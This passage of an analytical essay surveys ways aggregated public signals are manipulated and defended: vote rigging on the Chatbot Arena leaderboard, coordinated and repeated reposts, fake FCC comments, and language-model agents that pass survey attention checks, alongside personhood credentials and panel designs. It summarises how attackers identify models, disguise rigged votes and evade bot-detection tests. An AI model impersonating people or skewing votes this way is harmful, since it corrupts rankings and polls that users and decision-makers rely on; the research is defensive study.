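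The test in that last case worked against simulated attackers who supported their chosen model and otherwise voted at random, but attackers who followed the public ranking in their other votes resembled ordinary users and easily escaped detection. Unlike a coordination network, which flags accounts that are too similar to one another, this test flags voters who differ too much from the crowd, so it can also flag honest people with unusual tastes. For example, a user who mostly writes in a language that a low-ranked model handles well could look like an attacker.

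The researchers' answer to attackers who copy the ranking was to publish a slightly wrong one. The operator adds random noise to the scores before releasing them and keeps the true scores secret. Anyone who copies the published ranking also copies its errors. For each user, the operator calculates the ratio

Λ = (probability of the votes if the user follows the published scores) / (probability of the votes if the user is ordinary)

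For example, the true scores might give model A a 60% chance of beating model B, while the published scores give it 40%. Each vote for B then multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each vote for A multiplies it by about 0.67. A copier's ratio tends to grow over many votes.

More noise makes copiers easier to detect, but it also moves models further from their true places on the leaderboard. The researchers measured this displacement as the average number of places by which a model's rank changed. It harms people who use the leaderboard to choose a model, and closely matched models are the most likely to swap places.

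*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can be more efficient than the earlier simulations assumed. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can slightly affect the rank of a third. An attacker can therefore use every vote instead of waiting for the target model to appear. In a simulation built on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places when the attacker used this approach, and by about four when the attacker used only votes that involved the target. Min and colleagues then tried three defences.

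| Defence | How it works | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking repetition | Discards a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical ones | Removed 80% of the gain from a crude strategy |
| Likelihood test | Flags users whose votes are improbable | Caught random voting, but accuracy fell to 20% against a more efficient attack once about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal |
| Win-rate filter | Discards wins for a model that past votes make a clear underdog | The more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places |

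Mixing in the normal votes cost the attacker less than 15% of the gain in rank, so the disguise was cheap.

A more basic problem with the win-rate filter is that it judges new votes by old ones, and any defence that does this cannot distinguish manipulation from a genuine change of mind. In its strictest version, the filter discards any vote against a model whose past results give it more than a 70% chance of winning. If that chance is 75%, it rejects the votes of the quarter of honest voters who prefer the other model. If public taste later shifted towards that model, the filter would discard the evidence of the shift. The equivalent in the surveillance poll would be to reject "yes" answers because most people used to say no.

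### Comparing an account with its own past

An attacker who can imitate the crowd on a given day may find it harder to imitate a person over several months. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested whether changes in how an account behaves over time reveal manipulation. They represented each account's history as two strings of symbols, one for actions such as posting, reposting and replying, and one for content such as links and hashtags. In the version that worked best on coordinated campaigns, they split the strings into sessions at long pauses and measured how much each session differed from the one before. A program then compared the pattern of these differences with those of accounts already labelled as genuine or coordinated.

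Genuine users tended to change moderately from one stretch of activity to the next. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because their owners had repurposed them. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways. The method therefore still depends on similarity between sources, but it compares their patterns of change rather than their posts.

Ariyarathne and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision with recall, the share of the target accounts that a detector finds. Across 32 influence campaigns on Twitter, the new method averaged 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a method based on synchronised activity, 0.56 for one based on shared hashtags and 0.53 for one based on shared reposts. Other methods scored higher in some cases. On a botnet of 1,140 accounts, the new method scored 0.94, while the activity and repost methods both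 scored 0.99. On a campaign in Spain, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the repost method.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers used equal numbers of campaign accounts and ordinary ones, whereas manipulators are usually a small minority. The program was also trained on labelled accounts from the same campaign it was tested on, so the scores don't measure how well it would detect a new campaign. A crisis would make the task harder, because a genuine user who normally posts about gardening may suddenly share nothing but news.

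### One account that counts many times

A single account can sometimes look like a crowd. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can repost a message, undo the repost and repost it again, producing a new repost event each time. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026. Their data covered posts that X classified as Japanese, in discussions with at least 1,000 reactions.

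Only 0.20% of account-post pairs involved any repetition, but one account repeated the same post 4,437 times. The researchers counted an account as a repeater if it had reposted the same post at least three times, and 357,044 accounts met this standard. Of these, 8,685 accounts (2.43%) were responsible for 88% of the cases.

The repetition did not appear to draw reactions from more people. Toya and colleagues compared repeated posts with similar posts that an account of equal reach had shared only once, and found almost no difference in the number of people who eventually reacted. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out an effect, but it shows that activity can grow faster than the number of people involved.

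Anyone who reads reposts as a sign of support can correct for repeated reposts from the same account by counting each account once. This requires no judgement about motives. It does not help when one person controls many accounts, which is why some platforms rely on logins and identity checks.

Toya and colleagues also studied whether repeaters worked together. They counted how often two accounts first reposted the same message within 60 seconds of each other and compared that with the number expected if both had acted independently. A pair counted as synchronised only if the excess was too large to attribute to chance. Unlike the top-1% rule, this test should therefore yield few synchronised pairs in a population of independent users, however large the population is.

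### Fans, activists and breaking news

The main objection to this approach is that people often act at the same time for innocent reasons. Fans promote a singer's new release on the same day, activists post a slogan at an agreed hour, and strangers react to the same news alert.

News is the most serious complication for the surveillance poll. Hundreds of people writing about surveillance within the same minute would be odd in a quiet week but expected in the hour after a bombing. These people are not statistically independent, because one event prompted all of them, but nobody is directing them. An analyst who based the expected level of similarity on quiet weeks would mistake ordinary alarm for a campaign. Data from earlier attacks would provide a fairer comparison, but the company may not have any.

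Organised groups raise a different difficulty because their members do coordinate. Cinelli and colleagues treat coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. An account is inauthentic if its user misrepresents who they are. A coordination network would flag activists who coordinate without misrepresenting who they are, and miss a person acting alone with one fake account. Checking for bots would not solve this, since earlier studies found little or no correlation between coordination and automation.

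Facebook once defined "false amplifiers" as inauthentic accounts whose coordinated activity is intended to manipulate political discussion. Similarity between accounts is evidence only of the coordination. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that coordination does not reveal intent or authenticity. Cinelli and colleagues report that researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had limited success separating authentic from inauthentic cases. Some researchers have avoided the problem by assuming that exceptional coordination is always malicious.

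Data from X show that this assumption can mislead. The post with the most repeaters was a convenience-store chain's giveaway, which 18,874 accounts reposted repeatedly over a week because the rules allowed a new entry every day. Toya and colleagues attribute such cases to normal users, and none of these accounts habitually did the same with other posts. The entrants wanted a prize, so their reposts are weak evidence that they liked the chain, but the entrants were not part of a covert campaign.

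The history of the accounts distinguished organised amplification. Toya and colleagues classed a post as a target of organised repetition if accounts that had each repeated 100 or more posts numbered at least three and made up at least half of its repeaters. These posts were 9.5% of posts with at least one repeater, but they attracted 83.3% of the repetition. Nearly all of that repetition promoted Chinese-language material, most of it apparently commercial spam.

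In contrast, 80.9% of the political posts with a repeater had exactly one. A method that compares accounts with one another cannot detect a lone repeater. Toya and colleagues could not tell whether these accounts belonged to manipulators or to enthusiasts.

### Coordination as a matter of degree

Some researchers now estimate how strongly accounts coordinate instead of dividing them into coordinated and uncoordinated ones. Toya and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 2019 UK election that took this approach, and their own results support it. Among the 84,804 posts with organised repetition, 55.5% showed no synchrony on the scale of a minute. The rest ranged from slightly above zero to more than 0.9, with no natural gap. A score of 1 means that every account acted in synchrony. The researchers would count 6,360 posts as highly synchronised with a cut-off of 0.5 and 12,861 with a cut-off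 of 0.3.

The time window matters as much as the cut-off. In April 2025, 19.2% of new cases were highly synchronised within a minute, but from October the monthly share was below 5%. Meanwhile, the typical gap between an account's repetitions lengthened from about 19 hours towards 24. An analyst using only the 60-second window might have concluded that coordination was disappearing. Toya and colleagues hypothesise that the same accounts moved to a slower schedule.

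A score also allows a milder response than deletion. Suppose a trade union asks its members to answer an open consultation on surveillance, and thousands do. They are real people giving their own views, so deleting their answers would silence them. But if the organisers treated all the responses as a cross-section of the public, they would overstate the union's share of it. They could instead report the union's answers separately or give them less weight. The score could help them notice the group, but they would need other evidence to tell that it was a union and not a set of fake accounts.

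Investigators may be unable to remove a campaign's effects even when they can prove it was inauthentic. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) examines fake entries in Twitter's list of trending topics. Groups of accounts posted a keyword almost simultaneously and deleted their posts soon afterwards. These attacks produced at least 20% of the top-ten global trends in the study. Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose passwords the attackers had obtained, so a check on the owner would have found a genuine user.

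Many fake trends attracted no one else, but a few caught on. One promoted a candidate in the 2019 rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, and popular users then spread it to a wider public. Another, a slogan demanding that Syrians leave Turkey, drew wide attention and caused controversy. The simultaneous posting and deletion are strong evidence that someone engineered the start of these trends, but they don't show that the people who joined in later were insincere. If an analyst removed every fake post, the count would still include the real posts that followed, even those that people would never have written without the campaign.

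## The view that each signal's origin should be verified

Fake trends are hard to undo once real people have joined in, so some researchers would check where each signal comes from before counting it. They expect attempts to infer manipulation from behaviour to fail in the long run, because an attacker who learns which pattern a detector looks for can avoid it. They want to verify that every answer, vote or comment comes from one real person who is entitled to give it. This requires evidence of provenance, meaning who or what produced a signal and how it reached the count.

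### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, took public comments on a plan to repeal its net-neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that the state's investigation found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

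Both sides had fake support. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, and investigators never identified the source of another 1.6 million on the same side. The fake comments were split almost evenly, with 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against, but together they outnumbered all other comments by about four to one.

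MediaPost reports that the industry's comment campaign hired a lobbying firm, which contracted with lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that six lead generators were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead fabricated comments under real people's names. They reused names and addresses they had already collected, and one copied details stolen in a data breach. The Independent reported later penalties against two vendors that had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million consumers.

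Checking that each commenter existed would not have exposed the fraud, because many of the names and addresses were real, but the people named could expose it, and some did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) quotes a letter in which several of them told the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, that the comments expressed "viewpoints we do not hold". The investigators examined the campaign as a whole by tracing the vendors and reading internal documents, which revealed a plan to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. They found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

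The findings came out four years after the campaign began, long after the repeal. Schneier on Security (2021) adds that investigators caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI can generate genuine-seeming comments at scale. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, however, calls the reaction to fake comments overwrought and attributes it to a misconception about what such consultations are for. If a regulator reads comments for their arguments, a million copies of one argument add nothing. The damage is much greater when someone uses the number of comments to measure what the public wants.

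### The price of an account

The simplest protections make each fake signal slightly harder to produce. A rate limit caps how often one account can act, and a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, requires the user to complete a task that is difficult for software. AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles. A login is stronger because it ties each account to something the user must obtain, such as an email address or phone number, though people can acquire both in bulk.

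*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for what an attack on Chatbot Arena costs:

⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

The attacker needs N actions and the site allows m per account, so the attack takes ⌈N/m⌉ accounts (N/m rounded up). Each account costs c_account and each action costs c_action. The last term is the one-time cost of building a program that recognises which model wrote an answer, which the researchers estimate at $440. Without any protection, this one-time cost is nearly the whole cost of an attack.

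The table applies the formula to the simulated attack, which took about 45,000 interactions to lift a model from second place to first. All the prices except the $440 are invented.

| Protection | Accounts needed | Invented price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Free | $440 |
| Challenge at every interaction | 1 | $0.002 per challenge | $530 |
| The same, with phone login and a limit of 100 interactions | 450 | $0.50 per account | $755 |
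| The same limit, with a login that requires proof of identity | 450 | $50 per account | $23,030 |
| Proof of identity and a limit of 20 | 2,250 | $50 per account | $113,030 |

Identity checks and rate limits have to be used together. Without a limit, the attacker could buy one $50 account and use it 45,000 times, for a total of $580. But a tight limit also affects honest users. The researchers suggest that a site could set the limit at the median number of queries per user, which would restrict the more active half of its users.

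The site could also make an attack more expensive without verifying anyone's identity, by rejecting prompts that someone had already used. The attacker would then have to build a new detector for each prompt, at about $2.20 an action by the researchers' estimate, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. This works less well when a model's answers are easy to recognise, for example because they contain a hidden watermark that the attacker can detect.

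In the surveillance poll, each person answers once, so m is 1 and no detector is necessary. At $50 per identity, 300 false answers would cost $15,000. That would stop a bored student, but it would be unlikely to stop an organisation with the $4.2 million that the broadband campaign spent.

### Machines that answer surveys

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed the existing checks in online surveys to catch inattention and misunderstanding rather than opponents who adapt. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested these checks against a program that completes surveys by itself. One part of the program reads the page and enters answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main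 experiments. It receives an invented persona, with an age, education, income, state and party, and a record of its earlier answers. A general prompt of about 500 words instructs it to stay consistent with both.

Westwood ran the program 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, questions that careless respondents tend to fail. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, so these tasks rarely exposed it. When Westwood added an instruction to favour the Republicans, the share of runs choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while the personas' stated party membership barely changed.

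A small number of false answers can reverse the lead in a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. A one-point lead in a sample of that size is 16 people, so adding 17 supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Pushing the new lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false answers.

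But an attacker must first get the program into the sample. To save time, Westwood generated most of the data without the part of the program that operates the survey page, though he demonstrated the full process on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that he never tested whether the program could survive in a managed panel, where the company tracks each respondent's identity, devices and behaviour across surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The objection is still fair, and Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts that the panel selects.

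Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how many respondents look like machines. They gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to various AI agents and to respondents from seven platforms. They kept the five tests that best separated people from agents. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these, compared with 6.0% of respondents from Prolific and 41.0% from CloudResearch's MTurk service. Some of the online failures may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. The most effective test measured typing, for example whether keystrokes were unusually fast or regular.

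Experts without access to the tests built six agents to evade them, and the tests caught all six every time. Another agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, passed all four tests the designer tried to beat. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1.

Zhang and colleagues reason that nobody would run such an agent to earn money from surveys. That is convincing for ordinary fraud, but a manipulator doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 false answers would cost $324, a trivial sum for a presidential campaign. Getting 52 accounts into the sample would be harder. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Seven platforms are too few to establish that enrolment caused the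 difference, but the finding is a reason to check who joins rather than rely only on tests of how they answer.

### Choosing who may answer

A pollster can prevent people from volunteering by building a probability panel. The pollster draws addresses or phone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites only the people selected. If a country has 50 million addresses and the pollster invites 5,000 of them, an attacker who secretly controls 10,000 addresses would receive one invitation on average.

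Westwood thinks polls that recruit by random dialling or address are probably immune to his program, and that polls anyone can join are the most exposed. Random recruitment is therefore a better safeguard for the surveillance poll than any puzzle or login, but it can't ensure that the people invited take part. If supporters of surveillance become keener to answer after an attack, the composition effect remains even though every respondent is real. Random recruitment also can't protect a public leaderboard or an open consultation, because these are meant to let people take part uninvited.

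### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to verify people in these open settings. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives each person at most one. A government could offer one to everyone with a tax number, while other issuers could rely on biometrics or on records of who knows whom.

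The proposal depends on AI systems being unable to pass convincingly for a person offline or to break advanced cryptography. Enrolment therefore includes an offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The issuer also checks that the applicant has not already received a credential. The holder can then use the credential on many sites without enrolling again.

When a site asks for proof, the user's device replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the user holds a valid credential, which reveals nothing else. The site also receives a pseudonym unique to that credential and that site. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site can detect that the credential has already been used there. Two sites cannot link their pseudonyms to each other, and the issuer cannot trace where anyone uses a credential, even if the issuer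 and the sites pool their records.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If the company with the surveillance poll accepted credentials from five issuers, someone who enrolled with all of them might answer five times. Accepting a single issuer would prevent this, but it would give one institution the power to decide who counts. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers partly to avoid that concentration.

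### The people behind the credentials

Holders can also sell or rent their credentials, or lose them to thieves. Adler and colleagues would make credentials expire or require holders to authenticate again periodically, which limits how long a stolen credential is useful. A willing seller could presumably pass the check and hand the credential back to the buyer. People have already traded accounts this way. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. Many respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people abroad who wanted the payment. An attacker can also pay credential holders to vote as instructed, which the Chatbot Arena researchers regard as almost impossible to prevent if the attacker has enough money.

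People whose identities have been verified may still let a machine answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study that recruited participants through Prolific, which advertises them as "100% human, ID-checked". On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of them tried to copy or paste. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone gave it to a chatbot, but an identity check at enrolment can't show who writes the answers months later.

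Verification can bias the signal if it excludes some people more than others. Suppose true support for surveillance is 40%, a tenth of the population can't or won't get a credential, and only 20% of that group support surveillance. Support among everyone else is then 42.2%, so the poll would rise by about two points when the company introduced the requirement, even though nobody had changed their mind. If the company did this in the week of the attack, it would add a composition effect to the jump it was trying to understand.

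Some people will also answer differently once they think someone can identify them. The Chatbot Arena researchers expect that logins may change how people use the site. Personhood credentials should reduce this problem, but only if people trust the cryptography. People who distrust a government-issued credential are probably more likely to oppose state surveillance, so if they don't take part in a poll about it, the results would overstate support.

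Even a perfect system, with no sellers and nobody left out, would establish only that each answer came from a separate person, not whether that person was frightened or had believed a false account of the attack. In the earlier example of an 18-point shift, it would remove the two points that came from fake accounts and leave the sixteen that had other causes. It would, however, give the company a way to investigate those sixteen, because a pseudonym that stays the same on one site lets the company compare each person's answer this week with their answer before the attack.

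## The view that people should be compared with their own earlier answers

Most polls question different people each time, so a rise in support does not show that anyone changed their mind. Some researchers therefore prefer panels, groups of people who answer the same question in several rounds of interviews, or waves. An analyst can compare people with their own earlier answers to count how many moved in each direction and how many still held their new position at the next wave. These researchers argue that only a panel can provide those counts. A panel recruited before an attack also excludes accounts created afterwards to exploit the attack.

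### Who answered and who changed

Suppose half the public voted for the government at the last election and half voted for the opposition. After the attack, support for surveillance rises by ten points in both groups, but government voters also become more willing to answer the poll.

| | Government voters | Opposition voters | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents before | 50% | 50% | |
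| Support before | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of respondents after | 70% | 30% | |
| Support after | 70% | 30% | 58% |

To isolate the composition effect, the analyst applies the new mix of respondents to the old opinions, which gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Eight points of the 18-point jump therefore come from the change in who answered, and the other ten come from people changing their minds.

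Reweighting removes the eight points by counting each group in proportion to its share of the population. Government voters are 50% of the public but 70% of respondents, so each one counts as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Each opposition voter counts as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Among 1,000 respondents, 490 government voters and 90 opposition voters said yes. After weighting they count as 350 and 150, which puts support at 50%. A company that follows the majority would have changed its assistant based on the unweighted 58%, but would not have done so based on the weighted 50%, which is not a majority.

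The correction works only if the company weights by a characteristic that differs between the two groups. If both groups had the same mix of ages, weighting by age would leave the total at 58%. The characteristic must also be one that the attack cannot change. If the company asked people after the attack which party they preferred, some might have moved to the governing party because of the attack, and weighting that party's supporters back to half of the sample would cancel part of a real change. Gelman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which stated party perfectly matches voting intention and weighting by it produces a flat line whatever voters do. A panel avoids this problem because the company can weight by the answers people gave before the attack.

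The Xbox study of the 2012 presidential race did this on a large scale. Its panel was a poor match for the electorate, since 93% were men and 66% were under 30, but it was big enough to include more than 5,000 women. The researchers first divided the electorate into 6,528 cells by sex, race, age, education and state. Adding party, ideology and 2008 vote brought the number to 176,256. Only about 7,500 people answered on an average day, so most cells were empty. The researchers used multilevel regression to estimate opinion in sparse cells partly from similar cells, then weighted each cell by its share of the 2008 electorate.

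Demographic weighting alone had missed the problem because partisanship varied within each demographic group. Among white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, for example, Republicans made up a larger share of respondents after the first debate than before it. Democrats were less likely to take part for about two weeks but had returned by the third debate, 19 days after the first. An analyst judging by the shape of the curve could easily have concluded that opinion had reacted to an outside shock and then recovered.

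The panel also included 12,425 people who answered both in the week before the debate and in the week after it. Gelman and colleagues compared their answers directly and estimated that 3% of the electorate had changed their position at all. The largest group had moved from Obama to "other", a category that included the undecided. Results from a separate panel run by RAND, a research organisation, also suggest that few people changed their position. RAND questioned 3,666 people every week, paid them two dollars an interview and got answers from about 80%, while Pew's polls typically had response rates under 10%. Obama's share of the two-party vote fell from 55% to 48% in Pew's polls, but never dropped below 51% in RAND's.

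### Answers that vary by chance

Even a change in one person's answers may mean little. In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, participants were less consistent when the choice was hard, when they weighed more of the patients' characteristics, and when they took longer to answer. Carelessness therefore does not fully explain the inconsistency, and some of the people who took the task most seriously may have wavered most.

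The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. Each session included 60 comparisons between patients who differed in eight respects, such as life expectancy after a transplant and number of dependants. The researchers built a statistical model of each participant's choices in each session. They then applied a participant's models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. Low agreement, which they call model instability, suggests that the person had begun to weigh the characteristics differently. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

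Participants varied widely around the average. When the researchers split them at the median on both measures, 147 were stable in their answers and in their way of deciding, while 153 were unstable in both. Neural networks, each trained on one participant's choices, had error rates that were on average 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Errors for this group also tended to grow as the training data aged. A developer who collects preferences only once will therefore serve some people much worse than others, and the gap may widen within days.

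In a panel asked about surveillance, this noise would make people appear to switch even in quiet weeks. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 panellists supported surveillance before the attack. Afterwards, 160 have switched from "no" to "yes" and 60 from "yes" to "no", so support has risen to 50%. If about 60 people switch in each direction in an ordinary week, only the extra 100 switches to "yes" need explaining. The panel measures this 10-point rise with a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for two separate samples of the same size. But the company can't tell which 100 of the 160 new supporters changed their minds and which 60 merely wavered.

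### What a third interview adds

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, developed a test for whether changed answers last. They compare two accounts of where answers come from. In the settled-dispositions model, a person has a lasting tendency, U, and each answer departs from it only temporarily:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer at wave t, and vₜ covers everything specific to that interview, from the day's news to a misread question. In the active-updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so whatever moved the person also affects later answers:

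yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Two interviews can't distinguish these accounts. Someone who says "no" and then "yes" may have changed their mind, or may have given one untypical answer. A third interview helps because the accounts predict it differently. If people have settled dispositions, the best guess is the average of the first two answers. If they update, the best guess is the second answer, and the first adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

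E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

The value of φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative and close to 1 if only the more recent one matters. β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three panels between 2006 and 2014. Each panel had three waves, two years apart. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If people's dispositions were settled, about half of those 257 should give their new answer again in the third wave, because the untypical answer was as likely to be the first as the second. 147 of them (57%) did, which is about 18 more than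 half, or less than 1% of everyone who answered three times.

That question showed more updating than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions, and no question showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions panel by panel with a different statistical method. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Whether the respondent had a gun at home was one of the few questions that favoured updating in every panel. This is reassuring, since a change in gun ownership tends to last.

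A jump after an attack may last. Lasting change occurred on some prominent issues. All six questions about gay rights showed updating while political leaders were changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel that spanned the change of president from Bush to Obama, but only 0.57 in a later panel entirely within Obama's presidency. Vaisey and Kiley suggest that durable change seems confined to major public events, and a serious attack is such an event. Private events may matter more than these panels can show. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major transitions in people's lives.

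The test also misses movement that everyone shares, which matters in a crisis. The constant α absorbs this movement, so if every respondent moved one point up a ten-point scale and stayed there, φ would not change. An analyst therefore has to examine the average as well.

Support for legalising marijuana rose considerably, as support for gay marriage did, but the panels show little lasting change in individual views on marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the rise to younger people replacing older ones. An analyst should not reweight the data to remove this effect, because the makeup of the population itself changed, which changed what the public wants.

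### Interviews just before and just after

Few researchers have a suitable panel in the field when an attack happens, but some have an ordinary survey half finished, as in Britain when the London bombings occurred. They can compare people interviewed just before the event with those interviewed just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, explain when this comparison is trustworthy. It can substitute for a panel in estimating how far an event moved the average, but it can't show who moved, because the two groups contain different people.

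One of the design's two assumptions is that nothing except the event would make answers differ between the two periods. This may fail because opinion was already drifting or because something else happened at the same time, as when the 2016 attack in Nice coincided with France's national holiday. An attack also brings government statements and heavy news coverage, so the analyst usually measures the effect of the whole episode. The comparison can also mislead if someone chose the timing for political effect, as a partisan newspaper might with a scandal, even if the event surprised the public.

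The other assumption is that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to their opinions. Interviewers often reach retired and unemployed people early and busier people only after several attempts. In 18 of the 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who needed more attempts tended to be interviewed later. Interviewers may also work through a country region by region, a problem that *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* examines. If an attack then happened halfway through the survey, the people interviewed before and after it would differ by place as well as by date. The attack may also change who is willing to answer, which would again create a composition effect.

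Muñoz and colleagues recommend several checks and counted how many of 44 published studies had used them.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups' age, education and so on | Different people answered after the event | 33 |
| Use only interviews close to the event | The result depends on slow changes during the survey | 17 |
| Look for a trend before the event | Opinion was already moving | 11 |
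| Compare refusals and unanswered questions | The event changed who was willing to answer | 8 |
| Pretend the event happened earlier | The method finds effects where none exist | 6 |

Most studies thus compared the people who answered, but fewer than one in five examined those who didn't.

Muñoz and colleagues use the example of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris in January 2015, which happened during the European Social Survey. French respondents interviewed afterwards rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. When Muñoz and colleagues kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack and reweighted the earlier respondents to resemble the later ones, the estimated rise was 1.07 points. Differences between the two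 groups had probably masked part of the rise rather than created it. The more careful comparison used a sample of 301 people instead of 1,867.

Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores combining this design with panel data. If both groups had also answered an earlier wave, an analyst could check whether their answers differed before the attack.

### Small, slow and shrinking panels

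Gelman and colleagues note that few election panels interview the same people repeatedly, and that even fewer are large enough to measure moderate swings reliably. Even with 2,259 people answering the abortion question three times, the surplus of 18 lasting changes is only about 2.3 standard errors above zero, so a panel of a few hundred would have had little chance of detecting it.

Panels are also slow. A company that must decide this month can't use interviews held every two years, and when the next wave comes long after an event, other events will have happened in between. The company could question its panel every week, which would quickly show how many people had changed their answers, but not whether they would hold the same view a year later.

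People also drop out of panels. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 of these completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five, although the sessions were no more than three days apart and paid $12 an hour. Dropout is especially damaging if it depends on whether a change lasted. Suppose 100 panellists came to support surveillance after the attack, and a year later 50 still do. If 40 of those 50 answer the final survey, but only 25 of the 50 who changed back do, the change will appear to have lasted for 62% of the group instead of 50%. Weighting by age or party would not correct this unless those characteristics also predicted who changed back.

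Repeated questioning can also change the answers, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who had never thought about surveillance may start reading about it after the first interview. Others may repeat their old answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Kiley and Vaisey don't mind if the survey itself leads people to form lasting views, because they want to know whether adults update at all, whatever the reason. It would be a problem for a company that wants to know what the public thinks, because its panellists would gradually become better informed than everyone else.

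Questioning a fresh sample alongside the panel would help to reveal conditioning. The Xbox study made a similar comparison for another purpose. Using only the 327,432 first-time interviews, it found much the same movement in Obama's support, so conditioning was probably not a serious problem there. But people probably had firmer views on the presidential race than they would on bulk surveillance.

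### Which answer should count

Even with a perfect panel, the company would have two sets of answers from the same people. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some average of the two.

One practical reason to stay with the baseline for a while is that a manipulator who exploits the attack can't change answers people have already given. Another is that the assistant's help with surveillance can't be undone, so mistakenly waiting would do less harm than mistakenly helping, unless people would die because of the delay.

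But preferring the earlier answer assumes that people's calm judgement was better informed, which may be wrong. Some people may have opposed surveillance because they thought an attack unlikely or had never considered the matter. The attack gave them evidence about the threat. They may now exaggerate the threat, but they may equally have underestimated it before. On gay rights, a rule that always preferred earlier answers would have ignored people whose views had changed permanently.

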